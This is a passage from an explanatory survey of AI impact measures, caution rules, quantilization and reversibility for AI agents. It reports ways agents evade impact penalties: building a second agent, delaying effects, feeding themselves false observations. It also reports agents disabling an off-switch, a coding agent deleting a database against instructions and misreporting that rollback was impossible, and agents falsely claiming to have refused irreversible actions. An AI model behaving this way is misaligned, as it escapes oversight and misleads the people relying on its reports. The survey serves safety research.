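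Grid worlds have no weather, so these results do not show that random goals would work in the real world. Krakovna thinks most random goals there would concern things like the positions of air molecules. She expects AUP to cope with chaos if designers choose goals that people care about. For example, breaking a vase makes it harder to satisfy a goal that rewards vases, regardless of the weather. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner's first description of AUP, argues that the content of the goals may hardly matter, because almost any goal becomes easier with more power and resources. That is plausible for an AI taking over the world, but much less plausible for one slowly poisoning a river.

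### Whose options?

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP protects the agent's abilities, while people may need different ones. In the poison case, an AI that causes ten deaths among a million strangers may be just as able to make machine parts afterwards, so its penalty could be close to zero. Turner acknowledges in the original post that the agent's abilities are a stand-in for humanity's, partly because humanity's are complicated to define. If the designers added the goal of keeping those people alive, AUP would penalize the poisoning, but they would again be listing what matters.

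An agent might also avoid the penalty by placing power in a second agent. In a post titled *Appendix*, Armstrong argues that in many circumstances an agent could build another without triggering the penalty. The second agent could then become very powerful, and the first would still not be penalized. AUP measures what the original agent could achieve, and a separate machine's power doesn't necessarily increase that.

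Turner's post lists other ways an agent could evade the penalty. It could delay its effects until after the period that the penalty covers, or build a device that feeds it false observations, so that its abilities seem unchanged while it pursues its real task without restraint. Turner proposed checking that each step of a plan helps with the task, which would rule out steps whose only purpose is to lower the penalty. He expected this to work but had not proved it.

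The agent also still has an incentive to stay ignorant, because it calculates every Qᵢ from its own model. If it doesn't know whether diverting water will make wheat easier or harder to grow, the two possibilities can cancel out, as they did for floods.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents that send emails, edit databases and make payments have given comparisons of odds a more practical use. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns insuring such agents, defines a side effect much as Armstrong and Levinstein do. An action has a side effect if it changes the odds of what happens in certain parts of the outside world, compared with the agent doing nothing, and the agent cannot quickly and cheaply undo the change. A contract lists the parts that count, such as financial ledgers, legal commitments and security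 permissions. The examples do not include the weather, so the definition largely avoids the problem of chaos. It also excludes harm to anything the contract does not list.

Other designers list forbidden steps instead of measuring impact. *RLVP* (2026) trains language-model agents with a reward for completing the task and a penalty for breaking specific rules, such as changing something before reading it. In simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, the agents learned to follow the rules almost perfectly and still did the work. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth, though the small model tested rarely completed a task with or without the penalty. A computer can check such rules without forecasting anything, but the rules cover only the harms that somebody has listed.

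*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes several ways to catch risky actions. One system, ToolEmu, uses a language model to imitate the real tools, so that researchers can see what an agent would do without real consequences. This is a simple form of investigating before acting, though it can reveal only the consequences that the imitation includes. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider label it "read-only" or "destructive", but the labels are only advisory. An agent can learn from a label that a command deletes files, but it would still need a forecast to estimate how much the deletion raises the chance that a hospital misses an appointment.

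## Caution when outcomes cannot be forecast

Conservatism means using a cautious decision rule, which gives extra weight to bad possibilities or makes the agent defer to somebody else when it is unsure. Unlike an impact penalty, such a rule does not need a measure of how much an action changes the world. How well it works depends on what the agent is cautious about.

### The worst possible outcome

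The simplest cautious rule is maximin, which is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If a new coolant could poison a river and the old one could not, an AI following maximin would choose the old one.

In a chaotic world, no action rules out disaster. If the cooling AI speeds up its fans, a hurricane that would have missed a city next year may hit it. The same is true if the AI slows the fans or leaves them alone. Every option has the same worst outcome, so maximin gives the AI no reason to prefer one. Maximin doesn't even give it a reason to avoid steering hurricanes into the city, because it treats a 2 percent chance of a hurricane the same as a 60 percent chance.

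*Quantile Maximization* describes a family of milder rules under which an agent judges each action by a chosen point in its outcome distribution. Maximin uses the lowest point. An agent that used the 5th percentile would ignore the worst 5 percent of possibilities and judge the action by the worst that remained. It would reject steering, because a 60 percent chance of a hurricane is well above that 5 percent, and accept normal cooling. But it would also judge an action that raised the chance from 2 to 4 percent to be as safe as normal cooling.

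### Pessimism about models

An agent can instead be pessimistic about which theory of the world is correct. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealized agent of this kind. They note that an earlier researcher, Gaskett, had found pure worst-case reasoning more harmful than helpful in experiments. Their agent reasons with world models, each of which gives the probability of every observation and reward that could follow an action. It works as follows:

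1. The agent starts with a large set of world models and gives each a probability. After every observation, it raises the probability of the models that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others.
2. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a chosen level β, such as 95 percent.
3. It calculates the expected reward of each plan under every model it has kept. The lowest of these figures is the plan's pessimistic value.
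4. It finds the plan with the highest pessimistic value.
5. It decides whether to let a mentor choose the next action instead. The mentor can be a person or a control program known to be safe. The agent picks one world model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how much reward the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the plan's pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses. The mentor also chooses if even the best plan has a pessimistic value of zero.

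Suppose the cooling AI is considering a new coolant, and three models account for 98 percent of the probability.

| World model | Probability | Expected reward, old coolant | Expected reward, new coolant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The new coolant is harmless | 60% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| It slowly corrodes the pipes | 30% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| It poisons the river | 8% | 0.70 | 0.10 |

An agent that averaged over the three models would value the new coolant at 0.82 and switch to it. With β at 95 percent, the pessimistic agent keeps all three models, values the new coolant at 0.10 and stays with the old one. With β at 85 percent, it keeps only the first two models and switches. It would also switch at 95 percent if tests on the river lowered the third model's probability enough that the first two together had a probability above 95 percent.

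Suppose that each model also includes a 2 percent chance of a hurricane hitting the city, whichever coolant the AI uses. The expected rewards already include this risk, which lowers both columns equally. The agent's pessimism therefore applies to the uncertainty about the coolant, which tests can reduce, and not to the randomness of the weather.

This works only if the weather is random within each model. Suppose the agent instead has 1,000 models with no randomness, one for each possible exact state of today's atmosphere, and gives each a probability of 0.1 percent. Twenty of the models predict a hurricane in the city if the agent runs the fans fast, and a different 20 predict one if it runs them slowly. With β at 95 percent, the agent keeps 951 models, which almost certainly include some from each group. Every plan then has a hurricane as its worst case, as under maximin.

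### What the pessimistic agent guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, their agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, while the chance that it asks the mentor for help falls towards zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one toy example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

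The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, so either the mentor causes it first or it never happens. The designers don't have to know what the event is.

The proof uses a doctored copy of the true world model. The copy is identical to the true model until the event happens, after which it predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event hasn't happened, no observation can distinguish the two, so the copy's probability stays in a fixed proportion to the true model's. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the copy, any plan that causes the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The guarantee is

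chance that the agent is the first to cause the event ≤ (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent gives the doctored copy at the start. If w is one in a thousand, a β of 95 percent guarantees nothing, because the right-hand side is 50. To bring the chance down to 1 percent, β must be 99.999 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would raise the true model's probability and so make the guarantee stronger.

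The theorem covers only events that a program with limited time and memory can identify from the agent's history and its latest action. "Releasing a new coolant into the river" meets this condition, but "adjusting a fan in a way that leads to a hurricane next month" does not, because the agent's records don't describe the air precisely enough to tell.

The guarantee also depends on the mentor. In 1930, a pessimistic AI would probably not have been the first to release chlorofluorocarbons into the air. But its mentor might have been an engineer who thought they were safe, and once the engineer had released some, the lack of precedent would no longer have restrained the AI.

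Cohen and Hutter assume that the true model is in the agent's set, and they give no limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. The calculations would also be impossible in practice with a realistic number of models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a much simpler version for language models. A common way to improve a model's answers is to generate several and choose the one that a second model, the reward model, scores highest. But that answer may score highest only because of a mistake in the reward model. The pessimistic version lowers the score of any answer unlike those the language model usually gives, since the reward model is least reliable on such answers.

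### Quantilization

Another method, quantilization, needs no forecast of side effects. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), credits it to the researcher Jessica Taylor. The agent starts with a trusted range of actions, such as those a human engineer might take, each with its own probability. It ranks these actions by how well it expects them to accomplish its task. Then it keeps the top share q, such as the top 1 percent, and picks one at random in proportion to the original probabilities.

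Restricting the choice to the top 1 percent makes an action at most 100 times as likely as before. In general, if D(a) is the probability that the engineer takes action a, the agent takes it with a probability of at most D(a)/q. Let h(a) be the expected harm from action a, and assume it is never negative. Then

agent's expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × engineer's expected harm

If engineers cause a certain disaster in one decision in a million, an agent with a q of 0.01 causes it in at most one decision in 10,000. This limit holds even if every disastrous action is among the top 1 percent and the designers don't know which actions are disastrous.

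The bound is much less useful for common harms. If a hurricane hits the city in 2 percent of years whatever the engineers do, the bound is 200 percent. The real chance stays at 2 percent, because choosing an efficient fan speed doesn't make any particular storm more likely, but the agent needs Park's argument about chaos to know this.

If designers try to fix the problem by counting only changes from the baseline, the harm h(a) can be negative, because changes can be good as well as bad. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that this weakens the guarantee. Suppose 99 percent of an engineer's actions have a side effect worth +1, and the remaining 1 percent have one worth −99. The engineer looks harmless because the average is zero. But if the bad actions happen to rank highest at the task, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 will always choose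 them. The guarantee disappears if there is no upper limit on how good side effects can be.

### One decision or a hundred thousand

A small chance of disaster in each decision can add up. A cooling AI that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If engineers caused a disaster in one decision in a million, they would cause about 0.1 disasters a year at that pace. The upper bound for a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 is 100 times that, or about 10 a year.

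The bound can also fail completely if the agent applies quantilization separately to each step of a plan. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and an engineer has a 1 percent chance of taking each one. The engineer would take all three only once in a million attempts. But if each action ranks in the top 1 percent at its step, the quantilizer takes all three every time. If it instead applied quantilization once, to whole three-step plans, it would follow the disastrous plan at most once in 10,000 attempts.

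When an AI steers a storm, each nudge might be an ordinary fan setting even though no engineer would ever arrive at the whole sequence by chance. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to choosing a whole policy, a rule that specifies what to do in every situation.

The agent also needs a reliable description of the trusted behaviour, which it will often have to learn by watching people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains that in an unfamiliar situation, a learned imitation may give some probability to strange actions because it has no evidence about what the person would do. An agent that stays close to the imitation can therefore still behave in ways the person never would. The paper recommends a pessimistic imitation, which gives an action substantial probability only if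 all the plausible theories of the person's behaviour do. Sometimes no action passes this test, and the agent has to ask for help.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the behaviour the quantilizer starts from. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers, among other decision rules, but its quantilizers start from a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely, so the analysis is not direct evidence about quantilizers that start from cautious human behaviour.

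Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the score given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted. In pinball, an agent could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wanted it to avoid. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better by the designer's standard than agents trained to maximize the score. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one task, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers learned from limited samples of human play, so they only approximated the ideal version.

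Choosing the best of n answers from a language model has a similar bound, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the original model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a variant called Best-of-Poisson, which stays almost as close to the original model's behaviour as any method with the same expected score could.

### World models that bound harm

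A more ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI is safe before it acts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe systems with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. They consider the objection that the world may be too chaotic to model accurately enough.

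Their best reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. A model that cannot predict next year's storms may still show that an action raises the chance of a hurricane in the city by at most 0.1 percentage points. The specification must then also be stated in terms of probabilities. If it required that no hurricane ever follow the AI's actions, the AI would fail whatever it did.

Engineers already build safe structures without exact forecasts. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, gives the example of a bridge whose dangerous swaying is hard to predict because the interaction between the wind, the traffic and the bridge can be partly chaotic. Designers therefore make the steel, say, three times as strong as their calculations require. Holtman adds that no calculation alone can show that three is enough, so engineers also rely on standards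 and judgement that their profession has developed over time.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behaviour in a similar way. The world model can list things a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier must show that the AI is safe in every case. This avoids the problem of the contrary engineer, because an AI whose plan is safe with or without an override doesn't need to predict which will happen. But the list must leave some behaviour out, because no plan will pass if it includes an engineer who sabotages the building whatever the AI does.

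Errors in the world model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model's chance of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a year of cooling decisions, this lower bound is 90 percent if ε is one in a million, but less than 0.003 percent if ε is one in 10,000.

They also argue that an AI would need to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, and that if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be too. This is less convincing, because an agent that adjusts its actions using feedback only needs to predict a short way ahead. Its model might therefore be good enough to carry out a harmful plan but too inaccurate to estimate an upper limit on the plan's incidental harm.

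As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Some strategies need less knowledge than others, though. Quantilization requires trusted behaviour with a low rate of harm, but it does not require a model of how the harm comes about.

### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out how to calculate a bound on harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories. Averaging the members' risk estimates could hide a danger that only a correct minority sees. Taking the highest estimate is safer, but then even a far-fetched theory could block every action.

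Bengio and colleagues propose using the highest estimate among the plausible theories as the bound. The system goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. In the coolant example, the river-poisoning model has a probability of 8 percent and the running total is 98 percent, so its share is about 0.08. The system keeps the model if α is 0.05 and drops it if α is 0.1. They prove that if α is small enough, the bound will probably hold at every step, as long as the true theory was in the set from the start.

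Bengio and colleagues tested this with a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which exploded if a payout was too high. A safety filter blocked any lever whose estimated risk of an explosion exceeded a threshold. With α near 0, the filter rejected almost every lever, so the agent was safe but earned little. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the filter did about as well as one that averaged over the theories, so the experiment doesn't show a clear advantage for pessimism. They list excessive caution and the difficulty of calculating the probabilities among the problems still to solve.

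Unavoidable harm would also be a problem for such a filter. If every theory gives a 2 percent chance of a hurricane in the city, a filter with a 1 percent threshold would block every action, including doing nothing. The threshold should therefore apply to how much an action raises the risk above the baseline.

### Changes of plan in 2025 and 2026

ARIA, a British government research funder, set out to build guaranteed-safe systems in a programme directed by Dalrymple. Its *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) describes a £59 million effort to develop a "gatekeeper", a system that would use a formal world model and safety specifications to check other AI agents in a particular field.

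In November 2025 the agency decided to expand its mathematical tools instead of investing in specialized AI systems to use them, because general AI systems had improved faster than expected (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the part of the programme that was to develop the general workflow as cancelled. The new aim, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, is an open-source toolkit that lets large groups of AI agents produce "formally verified artifacts", such as software with a proof that it meets its specification. Faster proofs help the verifier, but they don't make models of the weather or human behaviour more accurate.

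LawZero, Bengio's research organization in Montreal, is working on a predictor called "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probabilities of events without any incentive to influence them. LawZero calls this property consequence invariance. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that Bengio and others published a paper on the design in late June 2026. Such a predictor would have no incentive to overlook side effects to help a plan succeed. But it could still forecast only so far ahead, and people's reactions to its forecasts could still change the outcome.

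### Penalties on uncertainty

Uncertainty makes side effects hard to control, so designers might penalize the agent for being uncertain. Holtman considers a car factory run by an AI that loses reward if its expected output varies too much. The penalty encourages the AI to gather information and discourages reckless gambles, but it also gives the AI a reason to make the people around it more predictable.

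Suppose the cooling AI's work depends on how much computing its customers do. Letting them use the servers whenever they like is worth 9 to the AI, and the result has a standard deviation of 3. Making them book every hour in advance is worth 8, with a standard deviation of 1. If the penalty is k times the standard deviation, the two options score

free use: 9 − 3k

advance booking: 8 − k

The AI prefers to make customers book if k is above ½, although the arrangement is worth less before the penalty.

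Holtman notes that people already accept some pressure to behave predictably, such as the signals road engineers use to make drivers more predictable. But an AI could apply so much pressure that it threatened human freedom or dignity. In Holtman's design, people can update the AI's goals through a special terminal, and the AI gains nothing by influencing how they use it. They could therefore reduce the penalty if the pressure became too strong.

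Penalizing an AI for uncertainty is most dangerous when the AI cannot reduce that uncertainty by learning more. If it is unsure whether a coolant is poisonous, it can lower the penalty by running a test. But no test can tell it what storms will come next year, so it can lower that penalty only by controlling the weather, which is an incentive that an impact penalty can also create.

Designers could reduce this incentive by penalizing only the disagreement between plausible models:

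total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their predictions

Suppose two equally plausible models predict that customers will use 20 and 24 units of computing, each with a standard deviation of 3. The variance within each model is 9 and the variance between their predictions is 4, for a total of 13. If the penalty applies only to the variance between predictions, the AI gains by finding out which model is right, but not by making customers' use steadier from day to day. It could still eliminate the difference between the predictions by forcing customers to use exactly 20 units, so the designers would also have to limit what the AI may do to people.

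## What reversible actions are worth under uncertainty

An agent that can neither predict nor limit a side effect may still be able to undo it. Nobody then has to know in advance what will go wrong, as long as somebody notices the problem and can fix it. For example, the cooling AI could try a new fan schedule for a week and return to the old one if a pump starts to rattle, even if nobody had foreseen that risk.

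### What an undo restores

Researchers usually call an action reversible if the agent can get back to the state it left. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, give every action a degree of reversibility:

φ(s, a) = the highest achievable probability of returning to state s after taking action a there

An action is reversible if φ is 1 and irreversible if φ is 0.

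If s means the exact state of the world, every action is irreversible, including doing nothing, because the atmosphere never returns to the same arrangement. The same problem can arise in a small game, such as a grid world that Krakovna and colleagues tested, where a box stands in the agent's way. The agent can push the box to the right and later push it back, but the agent then ends up on the other side of the box, so it has not restored the exact starting state.

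An agent can restore a coarse-grained condition, such as "the box is back in its place" or "the server room is at 22 degrees", but somebody has to choose that condition. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested ways of undoing the actions of AI agents that use software tools. For databases, they checked whether the tables and rows were the same as before and ignored how the file was laid out on disk.

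Reversing an effect on the weather should mean restoring the odds of each kind of weather. Running fans faster for a day changes which storms form but not how likely storms are, so nothing remains to undo. But if a new coolant has leaked into the groundwater, the odds of a poisoned well stay higher even after the AI switches back to the old coolant.

Other people may also change things before an agent's action is undone. Suppose an agent edits a shared document on Monday, a colleague adds a page on Tuesday, and on Wednesday somebody finds a mistake in the agent's edit. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit would remove both the mistake and the colleague's page. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem in controlled tests. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased later work, while a procedure that merged the changes kept it if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If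 the edits overlapped, the procedure left the conflict unresolved. A good undo therefore produces the inaction baseline, the document as it would be if the agent had never touched it, rather than the starting state.

### Counting what an action puts out of reach

Krakovna and colleagues used reversibility to measure distance in an impact penalty. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

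R(x; y) = highest achievable expected value of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever getting there. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, so a slow recovery counts as a partial loss.

The simplest penalty is 1 − R(current state; baseline state). It gives the maximum score of 1 to any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In the box world, it gave a score of 1 both to pushing the box aside and to pushing it into a corner, where the agent can never retrieve it. Agents with this penalty took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner, whatever the baseline.

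Relative reachability instead measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state, and takes the average:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a room contains two vases that the agent can break but not mend, and let γ be 1. The room has four possible states: both vases intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken.

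| What the agent has done | Conditions still in reach | Simple penalty | Relative reachability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken one vase | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Broken both vases | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The agent now has a reason not to break the second vase. In the box world, agents with this penalty took the slightly longer route and kept the box out of the corner.

Still, each broken vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, the tenth adds about 0.001, so an agent that has already broken ten has almost no reason to spare the other ninety. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most, which could help, but somebody would have to supply the weights.

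The exact calculation is also impossible outside small worlds, because it compares every pair of states, and a hundred vases that can each be intact or broken have about 10³⁰ possible states. Because the formula counts only losses, it shares a weakness with the version of attainable utility preservation that does the same. Agents trained on it with an inaction baseline disabled an off-switch.

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

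An agent can also estimate reversibility from experience. Anyone can tell whether a film of an egg falling off a table is running backwards, but a film of a swinging pendulum looks much the same either way. Grinsztajn and colleagues apply this idea as follows:

1. Record what the agent observes as it moves around its world.
2. Pick two observations from the same recording, no more than a set number of steps apart, and shuffle them.
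3. Train a neural network to predict which came first.
4. If the network is very confident that one observation precedes the other, treat the change between them as hard to reverse.

The estimated reversibility of an action is the probability that the original state comes after the state the action produces. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this is at least half the true chance of returning to the original state, for an agent that behaves as it did in the recordings. A very low estimate therefore shows that such an agent is unlikely to undo the action, though a more skilful one might. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, undoing one particular push takes at least 17 moves, which an agent moving at random would seldom find. The estimates for Sokoban were still highly accurate.

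In the experiments, a filter rejected any action whose estimate fell below a threshold, and the agent picked again. In one simulated world, the agent had to reach a goal and was not told to keep off the grass, which turned brown wherever it stepped. With the filter, it learned the task more slowly but never stepped on the grass, even during training. In another test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Choosing at random among the actions that passed the filter kept the pole up seemingly forever, while two standard learning methods lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The filter had learned only from random attempts that lasted 20 steps on average.

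If the threshold is too low, irreversible actions get through, and if it is too high, the agent may be unable to learn its task. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes using one threshold for every situation and notes that comparing only nearby moments hides actions that take a long time to reverse. It replaces the neural network with a running estimate and adds an explicit step that rolls back mistakes. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a similar network to recognize when the agent is stuck, so that it can ask a person to intervene.

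A network that learns irreversibility from the order of events should work fairly well in a chaotic world. It is almost impossible to tell which of two weather maps came first if they are from the same season, several weeks apart, so the network would not classify ordinary changes in the weather as irreversible damage. However, it might flag a harmless change that always runs in one direction, such as the advancing date on a calendar. It also cannot learn the direction of a change that has never happened, such as the first leak of a new coolant.

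### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why a choice can be more valuable because it is reversible. Someone who preserves a valley can still dam it later, but building the dam is irreversible. If they expect to learn more about the valley's value, preserving it has an extra benefit because they can use what they learn to decide whether to build. This benefit, called option value, does not depend on a dislike of risk.

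Suppose a new cooling method is equally likely to gain 10 units or lose 8. A permanent installation has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 unit. For 2 more units, the AI can install the new method alongside the old equipment and switch back if the results are bad.

| Choice | Result if the method is good | Result if it is bad | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent installation | 10 | −8 | 1 |
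| Reversible, and the AI learns the result in time | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Reversible, but the AI learns nothing in time | 8 | −10 | −1 |

Being able to switch back helps only if the AI learns that it should. If q is the chance that it discovers a bad result in time, the reversible version is worth 4q − 1. That is better than the permanent installation if q is above ½, and better than leaving the old system alone if q is above ¼.

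These figures assume that switching back prevents the whole loss. If a bad method does 4 units of damage before the AI replaces it, the reversible version is worth only 1, the same as the permanent installation, even when q is 1.

Waiting may be better still. Suppose another company is already testing the method and will publish its results in a year, and the delay would reduce the gain by 1 unit, to 9. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, because the AI adopts the method only if it works. But if nobody else is testing it, the AI learns nothing by waiting. People discover most unimagined harms only after somebody has acted, so the AI learns more about them from a small trial it can stop than from a delay.

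An agent that adjusts a fan will never learn how the adjustment affected distant storms, so option value gives it no reason to use extra resources to make that effect reversible. Reversibility is most useful against lasting harms that the agent could not foresee but that someone can recognize once they appear.

### Noticing harm in time

Reversibility can replace foresight only if

time to notice the harm + time to undo it < time until the harm becomes permanent

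*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives an example in which a user asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The purchase is reversible for a while, but the user notices it only when it is too late for a refund.

A deleted database can usually be restored from a backup, because someone notices the loss before the backup expires. Suppose a company makes a copy every night, keeps each copy for 30 days and needs four hours to restore one. If an agent deletes the live database, customers will complain within minutes, and the company will lose at most a day of data. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database despite instructions to change nothing. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

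Smaller errors can be more dangerous. If the agent slightly alters one column of prices and nobody notices for 60 days, every remaining backup contains the error. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) studied how often agents' edits to program files go wrong without an error message. Edits that identified their target by line number corrupted 99.1 percent of files when the file had since shifted by one line. Edits that searched for the text they were replacing failed visibly instead. Designers can therefore gain time to undo errors by choosing methods whose failures are easy to see.

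A released organism is a much harder case. Suppose an agent releases 100 insects to control a pest, and their number doubles every year. Crews can remove a population of up to 5,000, but surveys can't detect one smaller than 10,000. The population passes 5,000 after 5.6 years, and surveys detect it after 6.6, too late to remove it. If surveys were ten times as sensitive, they would detect the insects after 3.3 years, leaving 2.3 years to remove them. As in the horizon formula for chaos, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time.

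Harm from a slow change in public opinion may be impossible to notice in time or to undo. Suppose an AI that recommends news articles shifts support for a policy by 0.1 percentage points a month. Two polls of 1,000 people can easily differ by 4 points by chance, so polls would take more than three years to reveal the change. Even then, nobody would know whether the AI had caused it. By then, the change may have affected elections and laws. Switching the AI off wouldn't restore people's earlier views, and using it to push them back would be another attempt to influence them.

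The operator could find out sooner by withholding the recommendations from a random group. With 100,000 people in each group, the operator could distinguish a difference of about 0.45 points from chance, and a difference that large would take four or five months to appear. But people in the two groups talk to each other, so some of the change would spread to the comparison group and the experiment would understate the effect.

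Some actions also become permanent because other people come to depend on them. A data centre that moves its customers to a new system can easily move them back the next day, but a year later the customers may have rebuilt their own software around the new system. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early mistake can limit later corrections within a single task too.

### Undoing the actions of software agents

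Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exactly restoring what a software agent has changed:

- Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent, or whoever it acts for, can write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A backup meets only the first condition. If the agent has emailed a customer list to a stranger, restoring the file does not remove the copy from the stranger's inbox.

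When an agent can't exactly undo an action, it may be able to compensate for it, for example by refunding a payment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces this approach to database research from 1987 and treats an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. It classes reading a file or web page as needing no rollback, because reading leaves the outside world unchanged. That is usually right, but reading can still rule out later actions. For instance, a buyer who has seen a competitor's sealed bid may no longer be allowed to bid.

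Several systems build reversal into the agent's software. *Parallax* (2026) describes one that takes a snapshot of a file or database before any destructive change. The system cannot recall sent emails or undo requests to other companies' systems, so the paper recommends human approval for irreversible actions like these. In *POLAR* (2026), as Waghmare and Sufi summarize it, the software looks for a series of steps that would undo an action, and blocks the action if its reversibility score is too low.

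Rollback tools are still rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback method in only 27 of 435 works. Some of those only correct the agent's own memory, so even fewer can reverse an effect on the outside world. According to the survey, when an agent acts, it has to record the information a rollback would need, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

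It can also be hard to agree on what is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on a five-level scale. Of the 203 tools that could change something, they put 115 in the least reversible class. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 moved to a less reversible class. Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see a change and who could undo it. The ratings are drafts, but they suggest an agent can't simply look up whether an action is reversible.

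### Do agents recognize a step they cannot take back?

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether language models notice that looking at something can remove an option. In each of 60 small worlds, an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change events. Anything it has read stays true, so if it reads the wrong record, it can no longer change the fact it needs to change.

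Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the much older GPT-4o-mini read a trap record in between a quarter and three quarters of attempts. DeepSeek Flash rarely did. Except for GPT-4o-mini, the models that fell into the trap played perfectly when reading a record locked nothing, and after reading a trap record they almost always recognized that the change was now impossible. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of their mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. So these models could work out the consequence of reading a trap record, but often did so only after reading it.

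Time travel is an artificial setting, but real agents also make mistakes with the familiar irreversible actions they face more often, such as deleting a file. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, found that agents sometimes took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. The false claim is especially harmful under the detection-time rule, because a user who believes it has no reason to look for damage.

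*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gave 12 models an explicit option to quit tasks in 144 high-stakes scenarios with simulated tools, and found that quitting selectively made them safer. Automatic checks can catch some errors before they take effect. Althoubi's checker, which needs no AI model, caught 95.8 percent of invalid commands in a test of 9,930, but also rejected 10 percent of the valid ones. Such a check does not replace a backup, because a valid command can still delete the wrong folder.

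### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones". Its examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails and giving work to another agent. The model should prefer steps it can easily reverse itself over those the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it may need to make a backup, do a trial run or write down how to repair any damage. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for example, it should offer to archive them instead.

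The document also calls for the model to prepare for being shut down partway through a plan, because stopping there can be worse than finishing or never starting. For example, an AI running a cooling system should not simply stop after draining the old coolant but before adding the new.

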